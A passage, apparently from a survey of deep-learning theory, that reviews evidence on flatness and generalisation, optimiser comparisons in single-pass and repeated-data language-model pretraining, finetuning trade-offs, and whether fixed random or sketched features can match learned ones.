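To show that flatness causes good generalisation, an experiment would have to change flatness and nothing else. Han and colleagues (2025) attempted this for grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, by adding a penalty based on an estimate of the last layer's sharpness to the training objective. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) found that adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix can make this estimate arbitrarily large without changing the classifier's predictions. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore change in different ways under the same penalty. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the estimate removes the problem,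 and in 45 paired tests such classifiers then stayed aligned.

Flatness and generalisation can also move in opposite directions during grokking. When Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume of the low-loss region around the solution shrank steadily.

For the optimiser conflict, flatness is best regarded as a by-product that often correlates with good generalisation. The learning rate affects both, but in the CLIP results a higher rate gave flatter minima even when it made predictions on unfamiliar images worse. SAM is the best evidence for a causal role, because it optimises directly for flatness and usually lowers test error. However, it also generalised with layer normalisation, where good solutions can't be told from bad ones by their flatness. Vardhan and colleagues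 show that near-minimal sharpness can be sufficient for good generalisation in some shallow networks, but it is unknown whether ordinary training of deep networks gets that close to minimal sharpness.

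## Whether the conflict survives when training data is seen only once

Most of the experiments described so far trained networks on the same examples many times, but large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. In a single pass, every mini-batch is new to the model, so its loss on the batch before the update is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, and there is no generalisation gap. An optimiser that lowers this training loss faster also lowers the expected loss faster, so the conflict between optimisation and generalisation can't arise for new examples from the same source. It could still arise when the model is applied to other tasks, or when fresh data runs out and training repeats old data.

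### Reused and fresh examples

Single-pass training can also help explain ordinary training. In the Deep Bootstrap framework, Nakkiran and colleagues compare a network $f_t$, trained for $t$ steps on a limited set of examples, with a network $f_t^{\text{fresh}}$, trained in the same way but on new examples at every step:

$$\text{test error}(f_t)=\text{test error}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})+\text{bootstrap error}.$$

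The bootstrap error is the extra error that comes from reusing training examples. Measuring it required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so the researchers generated six million similar ones with an image model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They trained one copy of each network on 50,000 images for up to 100 passes, and another on up to five million images, each seen once. Both copies took the same number of steps, at most about 39,000, and the comparison ended early if the first copy reached 1% training error. The researchers measured error as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label.

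Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two test errors often differed by less than 3 percentage points. Another test compared a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters to a fully connected one with 1.2 billion, which could represent every function the smaller one could. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network generalised much better. The usual explanation is implicit bias. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the convolutional network also learned much faster from fresh images, and that this difference in speed accounted for nearly all of the difference in test error. They conclude that networks that learn quickly from fresh data also generalise well from limited data.

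This seems to contradict the optimiser conflict, but it depends on how quickly the network fits its limited training set. If that takes $T(n)$ steps for $n$ examples, then Nakkiran and colleagues claim that

$$\text{final test error}\approx\text{test error after } T(n)\text{ steps on fresh data}.$$

A method can therefore improve generalisation either by helping the network learn faster from fresh data or by making it take longer to fit the limited set. Random changes to the training images helped one residual network in the second way, as they hardly affected its learning from fresh images but meant it took longer to fit the limited set.

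Suppose the error on fresh data after $t$ steps is $1/\sqrt t$, and an optimiser fits the training set in 10,000 steps. Its final test error is then $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 1%. A second optimiser learns from fresh data twice as fast, so its error is $1/\sqrt{2t}$. If it also fits the training set twice as fast, in 5,000 steps, its final test error is still 1%. If it fits the training set four times as fast, in 2,500 steps, its final test error is 1.4%. On this account, a faster optimiser generalises worse only if it speeds up fitting the training set more than it speeds up learning from fresh data.

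The experiments are not precise enough to settle disputes between optimisers, because a gap of 3 points is larger than the 1.9 points by which large batches lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy in Keskar and colleagues' experiments. The bootstrap error was also larger when the training set was small or the images were not randomly altered, and it can be large in linear regression and near the peak of double descent.

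In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of batch size when training on images and on web text. When training reused examples, small batches eventually gave the lower test loss, as in the older experiments. With fresh examples, large batches gave the lower loss after any given number of steps. The researchers also increased the batch size partway through some single-pass runs. The loss dropped quickly and then followed a time-shifted version of the curve for a network that had used large batches from the start. So the noise of small batches seems to slow training without leading it to a different solution.

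For a quadratic loss, noise with mean zero provably doesn't change the average path of the weights, because the gradient is linear in the weights. The noise only spreads the weights around that path, which raises the expected loss.

Large batches had an advantage in this comparison because they used more fresh data per step. The experiments show that noise brings no hidden benefit in a single pass, but they do not show that large batches make the best use of a fixed amount of text. Vyas and colleagues also found that weight decay can lower the loss in a single pass, so regularisation can be useful even without a generalisation gap.

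### How much faster the new optimisers are

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. With fresh data, it is reasonable to judge optimisers by how fast they lower the pretraining loss. Several papers have claimed that their optimisers reach a given loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

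One study tuned eleven optimisers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text. That amount is 20 tokens per parameter, which an influential earlier study found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon, all multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling it separately for each weight. Their speed-up over AdamW shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A speed-up of 1.4 times saves 29% of the training tokens, while one of 1.1 times saves 9%.

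The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was the best optimiser with less data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount. Comparisons made before the end of training were unreliable because the loss curves could cross as the learning rate fell.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also compared eleven carefully tuned methods, but found that two variants of AdamW, AdEMAMix and Mars, did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. The most thorough tuning in the 2025 benchmark used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. AdEMAMix and Mars average out gradient noise, which helps most when batches are small.

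### New tasks

Both benchmarks rank optimisers mainly by their loss on held-out text. But people also use language models for tasks that are rare in the training text, and an optimiser could affect performance on those tasks even if it has no effect on generalisation to more of the same text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a 2026 study of pretraining settings, compared models in five groups, with only weight decay varying within each group. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results on later tasks, but in three of the groups some models had a lower loss and worse results than others in the same group.

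Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, tried to improve performance on new tasks while leaving the pretraining loss unchanged. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and training minimises their average loss. Two models can have the same average loss but lie at different distances from the best parameters for each source. Chen and colleagues argue that a model close to the minima for all its sources is also likely to be close to the minimum for a new task. They prove this for quadratic losses with curvature $a$, assuming that the new task comes from the same distribution as the $K$ training sources. The expected loss on the new task then exceeds the training loss by

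$$\frac{a\sigma^2}{K},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the positions of the minima.

Nexus encourages this closeness with a change to each update:

1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Take several mini-batches in turn, and for each one move the copy a small fixed distance against the gradient.
3. Give the copy's total displacement to an ordinary optimiser, such as AdamW, in place of the gradient, and update the original model.

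The copy computes the second batch's gradient after moving along the first batch's gradient. On average, this adds a small push towards parameters where the gradients of different batches point the same way, so a step that helps one source also helps the others. The method needs no extra gradient computations.

The table shows the results for a model with three billion parameters. The last five rows are accuracies in per cent.

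| Measure | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on text from outside the training mixture | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1 | 40.3 |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K makes the effect look larger than it is. The loss on that test fell only from 1.259 to 1.227, and a one-billion-parameter model gained just 2 points. However, Nexus lowered the loss on all eight tests at both model sizes, even where accuracy fell, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Muon raised the larger model's average accuracy by 2.3 points, but it also lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029.

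The theory explains the gain less well, because the predicted benefit shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ and, as Chen and colleagues note, pretraining often draws on more than 50 sources. Greater agreement between gradients also isn't always better. Making the inner steps four times as large increased the agreement between gradients, but the pretraining loss rose to 1.622 and average accuracy fell to 37.7%.

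### Finetuning after pretraining

Developers usually finetune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The model learns the new task but loses some of what it learned in pretraining, and a higher learning rate generally increases both effects. A fair comparison of pretraining optimisers therefore has to consider the whole range of trade-offs between these effects that finetuning can produce.

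Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared Muon and AdamW in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 finetuning runs, on models with 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every amount of data. After finetuning, models pretrained with Muon were better if pretraining had used little data, but those pretrained with AdamW were better if it had used a lot. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but at only 10 for the largest, half the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The reversal also occurred when the researchers chose the pretraining settings that gave the best results after finetuning.

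This is the clearest evidence that the optimiser conflict can persist when training data is seen only once, because the optimiser with the lower pretraining loss gives the worse final model. It may also help explain why Ruan and colleagues found Muon ahead of Adam after further training on instructions, since the result depends on how much data the models were first trained on.

Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimiser affects how well a model's predictions withstand disturbance. They measure this by taking the score of the correct answer, subtracting the average score of the wrong ones, and dividing by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the correct answer scores 6 and two wrong ones score 1 and 3, the ratio is 4. If the wrong ones score $-1$ and 5, their average is the same but the ratio is only 1.3, and a small change could put a wrong answer first. In the language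 models, Muon produced the higher ratio with little data and AdamW with more, matching the results after finetuning. The accompanying proof covers only a single step of training in a linear model, and compares Muon with gradient descent instead of AdamW.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* reports that models forget less, for the same amount learned, when they are finetuned with the same optimiser used in pretraining. This held for a small GPT-2 model pretrained with either Muon or AdamW, and for Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW and did better with AdamW than with Muon or LoRA. The proposed explanation is that each optimiser shapes the network's internal activity in its own way, so further updates from the same optimiser disturb existing knowledge less. Li and colleagues confirm the result for models pretrained with AdamW, but for those pretrained with Muon they found neither optimiser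 consistently better, so the rule may not be general.

Pretraining for longer can also make a model worse after finetuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. The model kept improving before finetuning as pretraining continued from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens, but once finetuned, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version and about 2% worse on some standard tests.

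The versions came from one unfinished training schedule, so their learning rates also differed. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, reducing the learning rate to zero in each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed it, and finetuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same trend. This sensitivity is a form of sharpness. A sharp solution can still predict new text well, but sharpness matters if someone later changes the weights.

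The decline did not appear in a model with seven billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter. The smaller model declined only beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, so the larger one may not have been trained for long enough.

### Repeating data when it runs out

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold. Developers may therefore have to repeat more of their data, and a generalisation gap then returns. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme case with only 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. With standard settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss on new text. Making the model larger also stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even when each used its best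 number of passes.

This looks like the size conflict, but stronger regularisation removed it. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest, compared with the usual 0.1. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with size and closely followed

$$3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 3.60 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the best combination of their methods would need about a fifth as much data as the standard recipe.

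Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* how weak regularisation can distort comparisons of training methods. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, overfit less than ordinary language models. With 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Strong weight decay reduced these losses to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from regularising the ordinary model too weakly. Adding the hidden-word task to an ordinary model's training still helped a little, about as much as 1.3 times the data would.

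The cost of repetition depends on how much unique data there is for each parameter. The simplest formula in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds to the loss expected from fresh data a penalty of

$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of passes after the first, $N$ the number of parameters, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $P$ a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the model therefore doubles the penalty if the data stays the same. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%.

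A larger model can still be the better choice if it is trained for fewer passes over the data. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the standard scaling law gave an optimum of 700 million parameters and ten passes, while a more detailed version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), at 17.7 compared with 20.4.

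Moderate repetition does little harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes when the total training was 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it was 300.

With a fixed amount of unique data, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion, but it barely changed when the unique data grew in proportion to the model. The order of the repeats also mattered. Training on one part of the data several times in a row before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, even though the model trained on each token equally often.

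## Whether fixed features can match learned ones

Component-based sketching avoids the hard part of training by fixing the features in advance, but a model that can't change its features may fit some targets badly. On the small regression problems that Wang and colleagues tried, component-based sketching was about as accurate as the best trained networks. But theorems show that the number of fixed features needed can grow very quickly with the number of input variables.

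### Two synthetic functions

Wang and colleagues generated 2,000 training examples from each of two functions, with inputs spread uniformly over a ball. Both functions depend only on the distance from the centre. The function $f_1$ has three inputs and is a cubic polynomial in that distance, while $f_2$ has four inputs and is a smooth bump that falls to zero near the edge. They added random noise to the training outputs but not to the 1,000 test outputs. They compared random sketching, deep networks trained with SGD or Adam, and thirteen ways of training a network with one hidden layer.

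The table gives root-mean-square test errors, in thousandths for $f_1$ and hundredths for $f_2$. The noise level is a standard deviation.

| Function and noise | Component-based sketching | Random sketching | Best shallow network | Deep network, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, none | 0.52 | 1.70 | 2.48 | 17.87 |
| $f_1$, 0.1 | 13.51 | 19.11 | 18.96 | 19.35 |
| $f_1$, 0.3 | 19.56 | 19.24 | 20.08 | 20.53 |
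| $f_2$, none | 1.71 | 4.79 | 6.75 | 2.88 |
| $f_2$, 0.1 | 7.02 | 10.93 | 9.76 | 3.45 |
| $f_2$, 0.3 | 11.70 | 15.27 | 14.32 | 7.12 |

Always predicting the average output would give an error of 19.7 on $f_1$ and 19.2 on $f_2$, so no method learned anything useful about $f_1$ when the noise was 0.3. Without noise, sketching's error on $f_1$ was 34 times smaller than SGD's. But it was only about five times smaller than that of the best trained network, a shallow one that reached 2.48 with BFGS, a close relative of L-BFGS.

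On $f_2$, SGD was clearly better once the noise reached 0.1. Each feature in a least-squares fit increases the error caused by noise. For linear models with normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error from noise alone is about $0.1^2\,p/(2{,}000-p)$ with $p$ features. The sketch could therefore use only slightly more than 200 features to match SGD's error of 0.0345, even if those features represented $f_2$ perfectly.

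Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the generalisation gap by an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. In a linear model with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, a direction in which the features have variance $\mu$ adds $(\mu/(\mu+\lambda))^2$ to this dimension, so a direction with $\mu=9\lambda$ adds 0.81 and one with $\mu=\lambda/9$ adds 0.01. For a network, Kharel and colleagues use the gradients at the trained weights as features, and also account for the curvature of the loss. In their experiments, these features were more compressed after training than at the random starting point. Their bound covers new noise at the same inputs but does not extend to new inputs.

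The results on $f_1$ also agree with the approximation theorem for sketching. As a function of three inputs, $f_1$ has a sharp point at the centre of the ball, like the tip of a cone, which limits its smoothness to just under 2.5. The theorem then predicts that using more than two powers per interval ($J=2$) won't make the error fall any faster. Without noise, the error was 1.07 with $J=1$, 0.58 with $J=2$ and 0.52 with $J=5$.

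Spreading the directions evenly made the results more reliable. On $f_2$ without noise, the standard deviation of the error across trials was 7.63 for random sketching and 0.28 for component-based sketching. For random sketching, this was larger than the average error.

### How strong the competitors were

The deep networks could probably have done much better on $f_1$. Those trained with SGD explained only about a sixth of the variance, and those trained with Adam, with an error of 18.69, explained about a tenth. The same SGD settings worked well on $f_2$, whose values vary about ten times as much, so rescaling the outputs of $f_1$ might have helped.

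Adam also did badly on $f_2$, with an error of 16.58 without noise. Wang and colleagues started both optimisers at a learning rate of 0.05 and lowered it by 1% every 100 passes. That starting rate is high for Adam. In similar regression experiments with small networks, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) used rates between 0.001 and 0.01. The size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so at a rate of 0.05 a weight can move by about 0.05 per step even when the network needs only a tiny change. Large steps can also leave a ReLU neuron with an output of zero for every training example. Its gradient is then zero, and lowering the learning rate later doesn't revive it. Wang and colleagues attribute Adam's results to vanishing gradients, which would fit this explanation.

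They report each method at its best settings from a grid of 10,000 combinations for component-based sketching and 100 for the deep networks. At every noise level, the score they report for sketching is the lowest test error among the five values of $J$, so they appear to have chosen $J$ using the test data. The choice of $J$ usually makes little difference, but on $f_1$ with noise of 0.5 the error was 20.98 with $J=1$ and 61.39 with $J=5$.

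### Six real datasets

The real datasets are all tables of measurements. The trained-network column shows the best result from fifteen training methods for each dataset, which favours the networks.

| Target | Inputs | Training examples | Component-based sketching | Best trained network | Random sketching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality | 11 | 1,279 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| White wine quality | 11 | 3,918 | 0.698 | 0.686 | 0.766 |
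| Abalone age | 8 | 3,342 | 2.11 | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| Power plant output | 4 | 7,654 | 3.82 | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Steelworks energy use | 17 | 17,520 | 0.0266 | 0.0265 | 0.0642 |
| Roasting quality | 65 | 14,592 | 0.0943 | 0.0941 | 0.1185 |

Component-based sketching had the lowest error only on the abalone data, but it was within 2% of the best on the other five datasets. These differences are all smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Sketching has a practical advantage because its error was always close to the lowest, whereas the best training method varied by dataset. On the steelworks data, for example, sketching had an error a third lower than that of the deep network trained with SGD.

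Some of the networks failed for avoidable reasons. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, produced no result on three datasets because its gradients exploded, and SGD failed in the same way on the power plant data. Wang and colleagues had rescaled the inputs but not the outputs, and the plant's output is in the hundreds of megawatts. With squared loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so the first steps were very large. A linear solve doesn't have this problem, and dividing the outputs by their standard deviation, a routine precaution, would probably have prevented it in the networks.

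### The cost of more inputs

The theorems behind component-based sketching require about $n^{d-1}$ directions and $Jn^d$ features, where $n$ is the number of intervals per direction and $d$ is the number of inputs. If $J=5$, three inputs with ten intervals require 5,000 features, while the eleven inputs in the wine data require 885,735 even with three intervals, for fewer than 4,000 examples. Wang and colleagues did not follow this rule, and used at most 400 directions in the synthetic tests and 200 on the real data, where eleven inputs with three intervals require about 59,000.

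The theorems make up for this growth by assuming smoother targets. The target needs smoothness $s=r+(d-1)/2$, so with $d=11$ inputs and $r=1$ it must have six derivatives. The best number of intervals is then of order $|D|^{1/23}$, where $|D|$ is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, this is about 1.4 for the white wine data, and two intervals would require more than 8 million examples. For such data, under the theory, the best choice is in effect one interval, and so a single polynomial, in each direction.

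A simple model of this kind might explain the good results on real data. With $J=3$ and one interval, each direction contributes a quadratic function, and 200 directions in general position can represent every quadratic function of up to 19 inputs, which covers five of the six datasets. Wine quality or power output may be close to a low-degree polynomial of the measurements. Wang and colleagues did not include ordinary polynomial regression among their 17 methods, so their results don't show whether the network components improve on it. They also left out tree ensembles, a standard choice for tabular data.

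### Functions that fixed features represent badly

Fixed directions are a disadvantage when the target depends on a direction that isn't among them. With 200 evenly spread directions, the closest one is typically about 5 degrees from the target's direction when there are three inputs, and about 40 degrees when there are eleven.

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) begins with the simplest case, a linear target $w^*\cdot x$ where $w^*$ has length one. If each feature is a random linear function of $d$ normally distributed inputs, a model with $k$ features can represent only the part of $w^*$ that lies in the $k$-dimensional space they span. On average, this part accounts for a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w^*$. With half as many features as inputs, a squared error of about one half therefore remains.

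For a nonlinear target the cost can be exponential. Let the target be a single ReLU neuron, $\max(w^*\cdot x+b^*,0)$, and let the model be a sum of $k$ features with output weights $u_i$. Yehudai and Shamir prove that for some such neuron, a squared error of at most $1/50$ requires

$$k\cdot\max_i|u_i|\;\ge\;\frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for some constant $c>0$. Either the number of features or the output weights must therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The features can be almost anything, including deep networks with random weights, as long as their distribution doesn't depend on the target.

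The proof uses a zigzag wave built from about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons that all point in one direction $w$. When $w$ is long, the wave oscillates quickly, so for a random choice of $w$ it is almost uncorrelated with any given function. A moderate number of features with moderate weights therefore can't reproduce most such waves. If the features could represent every neuron in a wave, they could also represent the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they can't represent.

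The theorem rules out only a very accurate fit, because the permitted error is tiny compared with the neuron's output. The vector $w^*$ has length $d^3$ and the bias can be as large as about $6d^4$. If we divide everything by $d^3$ so that the weight vector has length one, the permitted squared error becomes $1/(50d^6)$, which is $2\times10^{-8}$ for ten inputs.

If every feature begins with a random linear transformation of the inputs, as random neurons do, any $w^*$ of the given length is hard to fit. For arbitrary features, including kernels and the evenly spread directions of component-based sketching, the proof guarantees only that some hard $w^*$ exists, because a single feature that happened to point along a particular $w^*$ would solve the problem.

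This doesn't contradict the optimal rates for component-based sketching, because those rates describe the hardest target of a given smoothness. A single neuron is an easy target for a method that can find its direction.

Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, strengthened the lower bound and settled a question Yehudai and Shamir had left open. They also explained that such results concern squared error because proving an equally strong bound on the share of misclassified examples would resolve a long-standing problem in the theory of circuits.

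At ordinary levels of accuracy the gap is smaller. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) considers how well kernels that treat all directions alike can learn a neuron with $d$ inputs and weights of length one. If the number of examples is well above $d^\ell$ but well below $d^{\ell+1}$, such a kernel learns only the part of the neuron that a polynomial of degree $\ell$ can capture. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, the best linear fit leaves 27% of the variance unexplained and the best quadratic leaves 3.3%. With 100 inputs, the kernel's error should therefore stay near 27% until the number of examples approaches 10,000, and then fall towards 3.3%. Under some technical conditions on the neuron, gradient descent needs only about $d\log d$ examples, and its error keeps shrinking with more examples.

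Fixed features can do much worse than learned ones on targets built up in several layers. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) describes a family of such targets that a deep network learns almost perfectly from a number of examples polynomial in $d$. Kernel methods fail on at least 99% of the family with comparable amounts of data.

### Bounds that hold for every input distribution

Each of these separations assumes a particular distribution of inputs. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removes this assumption. The input consists of $m$ blocks of bits, and each block has its own hidden list of required bit values. The label is positive if at least one block meets all its requirements. For any distribution of inputs, a two-layer ReLU network learns any such rule in time $e^{m^{2/3}}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. A fixed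 set of features that can represent all the rules must contain at least $2^{cm}$ features for some constant $c>0$.

The comparison isn't quite even, because Barzilai allows the network a small error rate but requires the fixed features to represent every rule exactly. Kamath and colleagues had found a family of rules for which exact representation takes exponentially many features, but polynomially many random features are enough if small errors are allowed. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) also concludes that a bound on exact representation need not rule out learning with random features.

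Barzilai's training method is close to sketching. It takes one gradient step on the hidden layer, using only the sign of each component, then fixes that layer and fits the output weights. Fitting these weights is a convex problem, as it is with random features. A single update that uses the labels is enough to make random features useful for these rules, though the network has to be extremely wide. A method like this could learn some features while keeping the final stage convex.

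### Tangent-kernel features on images

Fixed features for images are usually based on the structure of a network. One choice is the gradients of a very wide network at its random starting point. The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel, and regression with this kernel gives the same predictions as an infinitely wide network trained with squared loss. But the kernel takes a lot of computation for convolutional networks, because comparing two images takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of pixels, and CIFAR-10 has over a billion pairs of training images.

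In *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features* (2021), Zandieh, Han and colleagues replaced the kernel with explicit features whose inner products approximate it. They approximated the functions that make up the kernel with polynomials, then compressed the resulting long vectors with random matrices. The time per image grows only linearly with the number of pixels, and the last step is ordinary linear regression. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with the accuracies of the exact kernel and the trained network taken from earlier work.

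| Method | Features | Test accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketched kernel | 4,096 | 67.58% | 780 |
| Sketched kernel | 16,384 | 72.06% | 5,160 |
| Gradients of a random network | 42,816 | 65.21% | 580 |
| Exact kernel | – | 70.47% | over 1,000,000 |
| Trained convolutional network | – | 63.81% | – |

The larger sketch was over 150 times faster than the exact kernel and slightly more accurate. Zandieh and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to a regularising effect of the approximation. The sketch also beat the trained network, but that network was a weak baseline. The best sketch makes more than six times as many errors as Geiping and colleagues' ResNet-18.

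Sketching can also lose much of a kernel's accuracy. On a regression task with 53,500 examples from CT scans, the mean squared error was 30.5 with the exact kernel and 46.5 with the sketch. But the exact kernel ran out of memory on a dataset of 467,315 songs. There, the sketch had an error of 92.8 after 36 seconds, compared with 109.5 after 231 seconds for an older type of random feature.

### Where fixed features are enough

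The evidence for fixed features is strongest on tabular data. Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues (2026), in *Random Voronoi Networks*, build each feature from two training inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, by comparing a new input's distances to them:

$$h_{ij}(x)=\|x-x_j\|^2-\|x-x_i\|^2.$$

The terms in $\|x\|^2$ cancel, so $h_{ij}$ is linear in $x$ and an ordinary neuron can compute it. For the points $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ it is $4-4x_1$, which changes sign halfway between them. The directions therefore depend on the data instead of being spread evenly over the sphere. With every pair of examples and suitable later layers, the network reproduces nearest-neighbour prediction exactly. But 2,000 examples would give almost 4 million features, so Verma and colleagues use a sample of the pairs. In their experiments, the features worked better than standard random features and improved the results of other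 models, from linear ones to recent deep networks for tabular data.

These features use the training inputs but not their labels, so Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound still applies to them. If the inputs are normally distributed, their positions don't reveal the direction that matters for the target. In real tabular data, the inputs are often more informative, because their main patterns tend to be related to the output.

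The design of untrained features still affects accuracy. *RVFL-X* (2025) compares twelve kinds of randomised network on small tabular datasets, and their accuracies range from 69% to 85% on one dataset about chess endgames.

Fixed features are a reasonable choice when the target is smooth in a handful of inputs or close to a low-degree polynomial. A quadratic function of 11 inputs has 78 coefficients, which a few thousand examples can determine. A quadratic function of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has 308,505, about five times the number of training images. If the target depends on only a few directions, a trained network can find them and needs far fewer examples. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) notes that fixed-feature methods need much more data than trained two-layer networks to benefit from such structure. Building convolutional structure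 into the fixed features reduces this disadvantage on images, but the CIFAR-10 results show a large gap remains.
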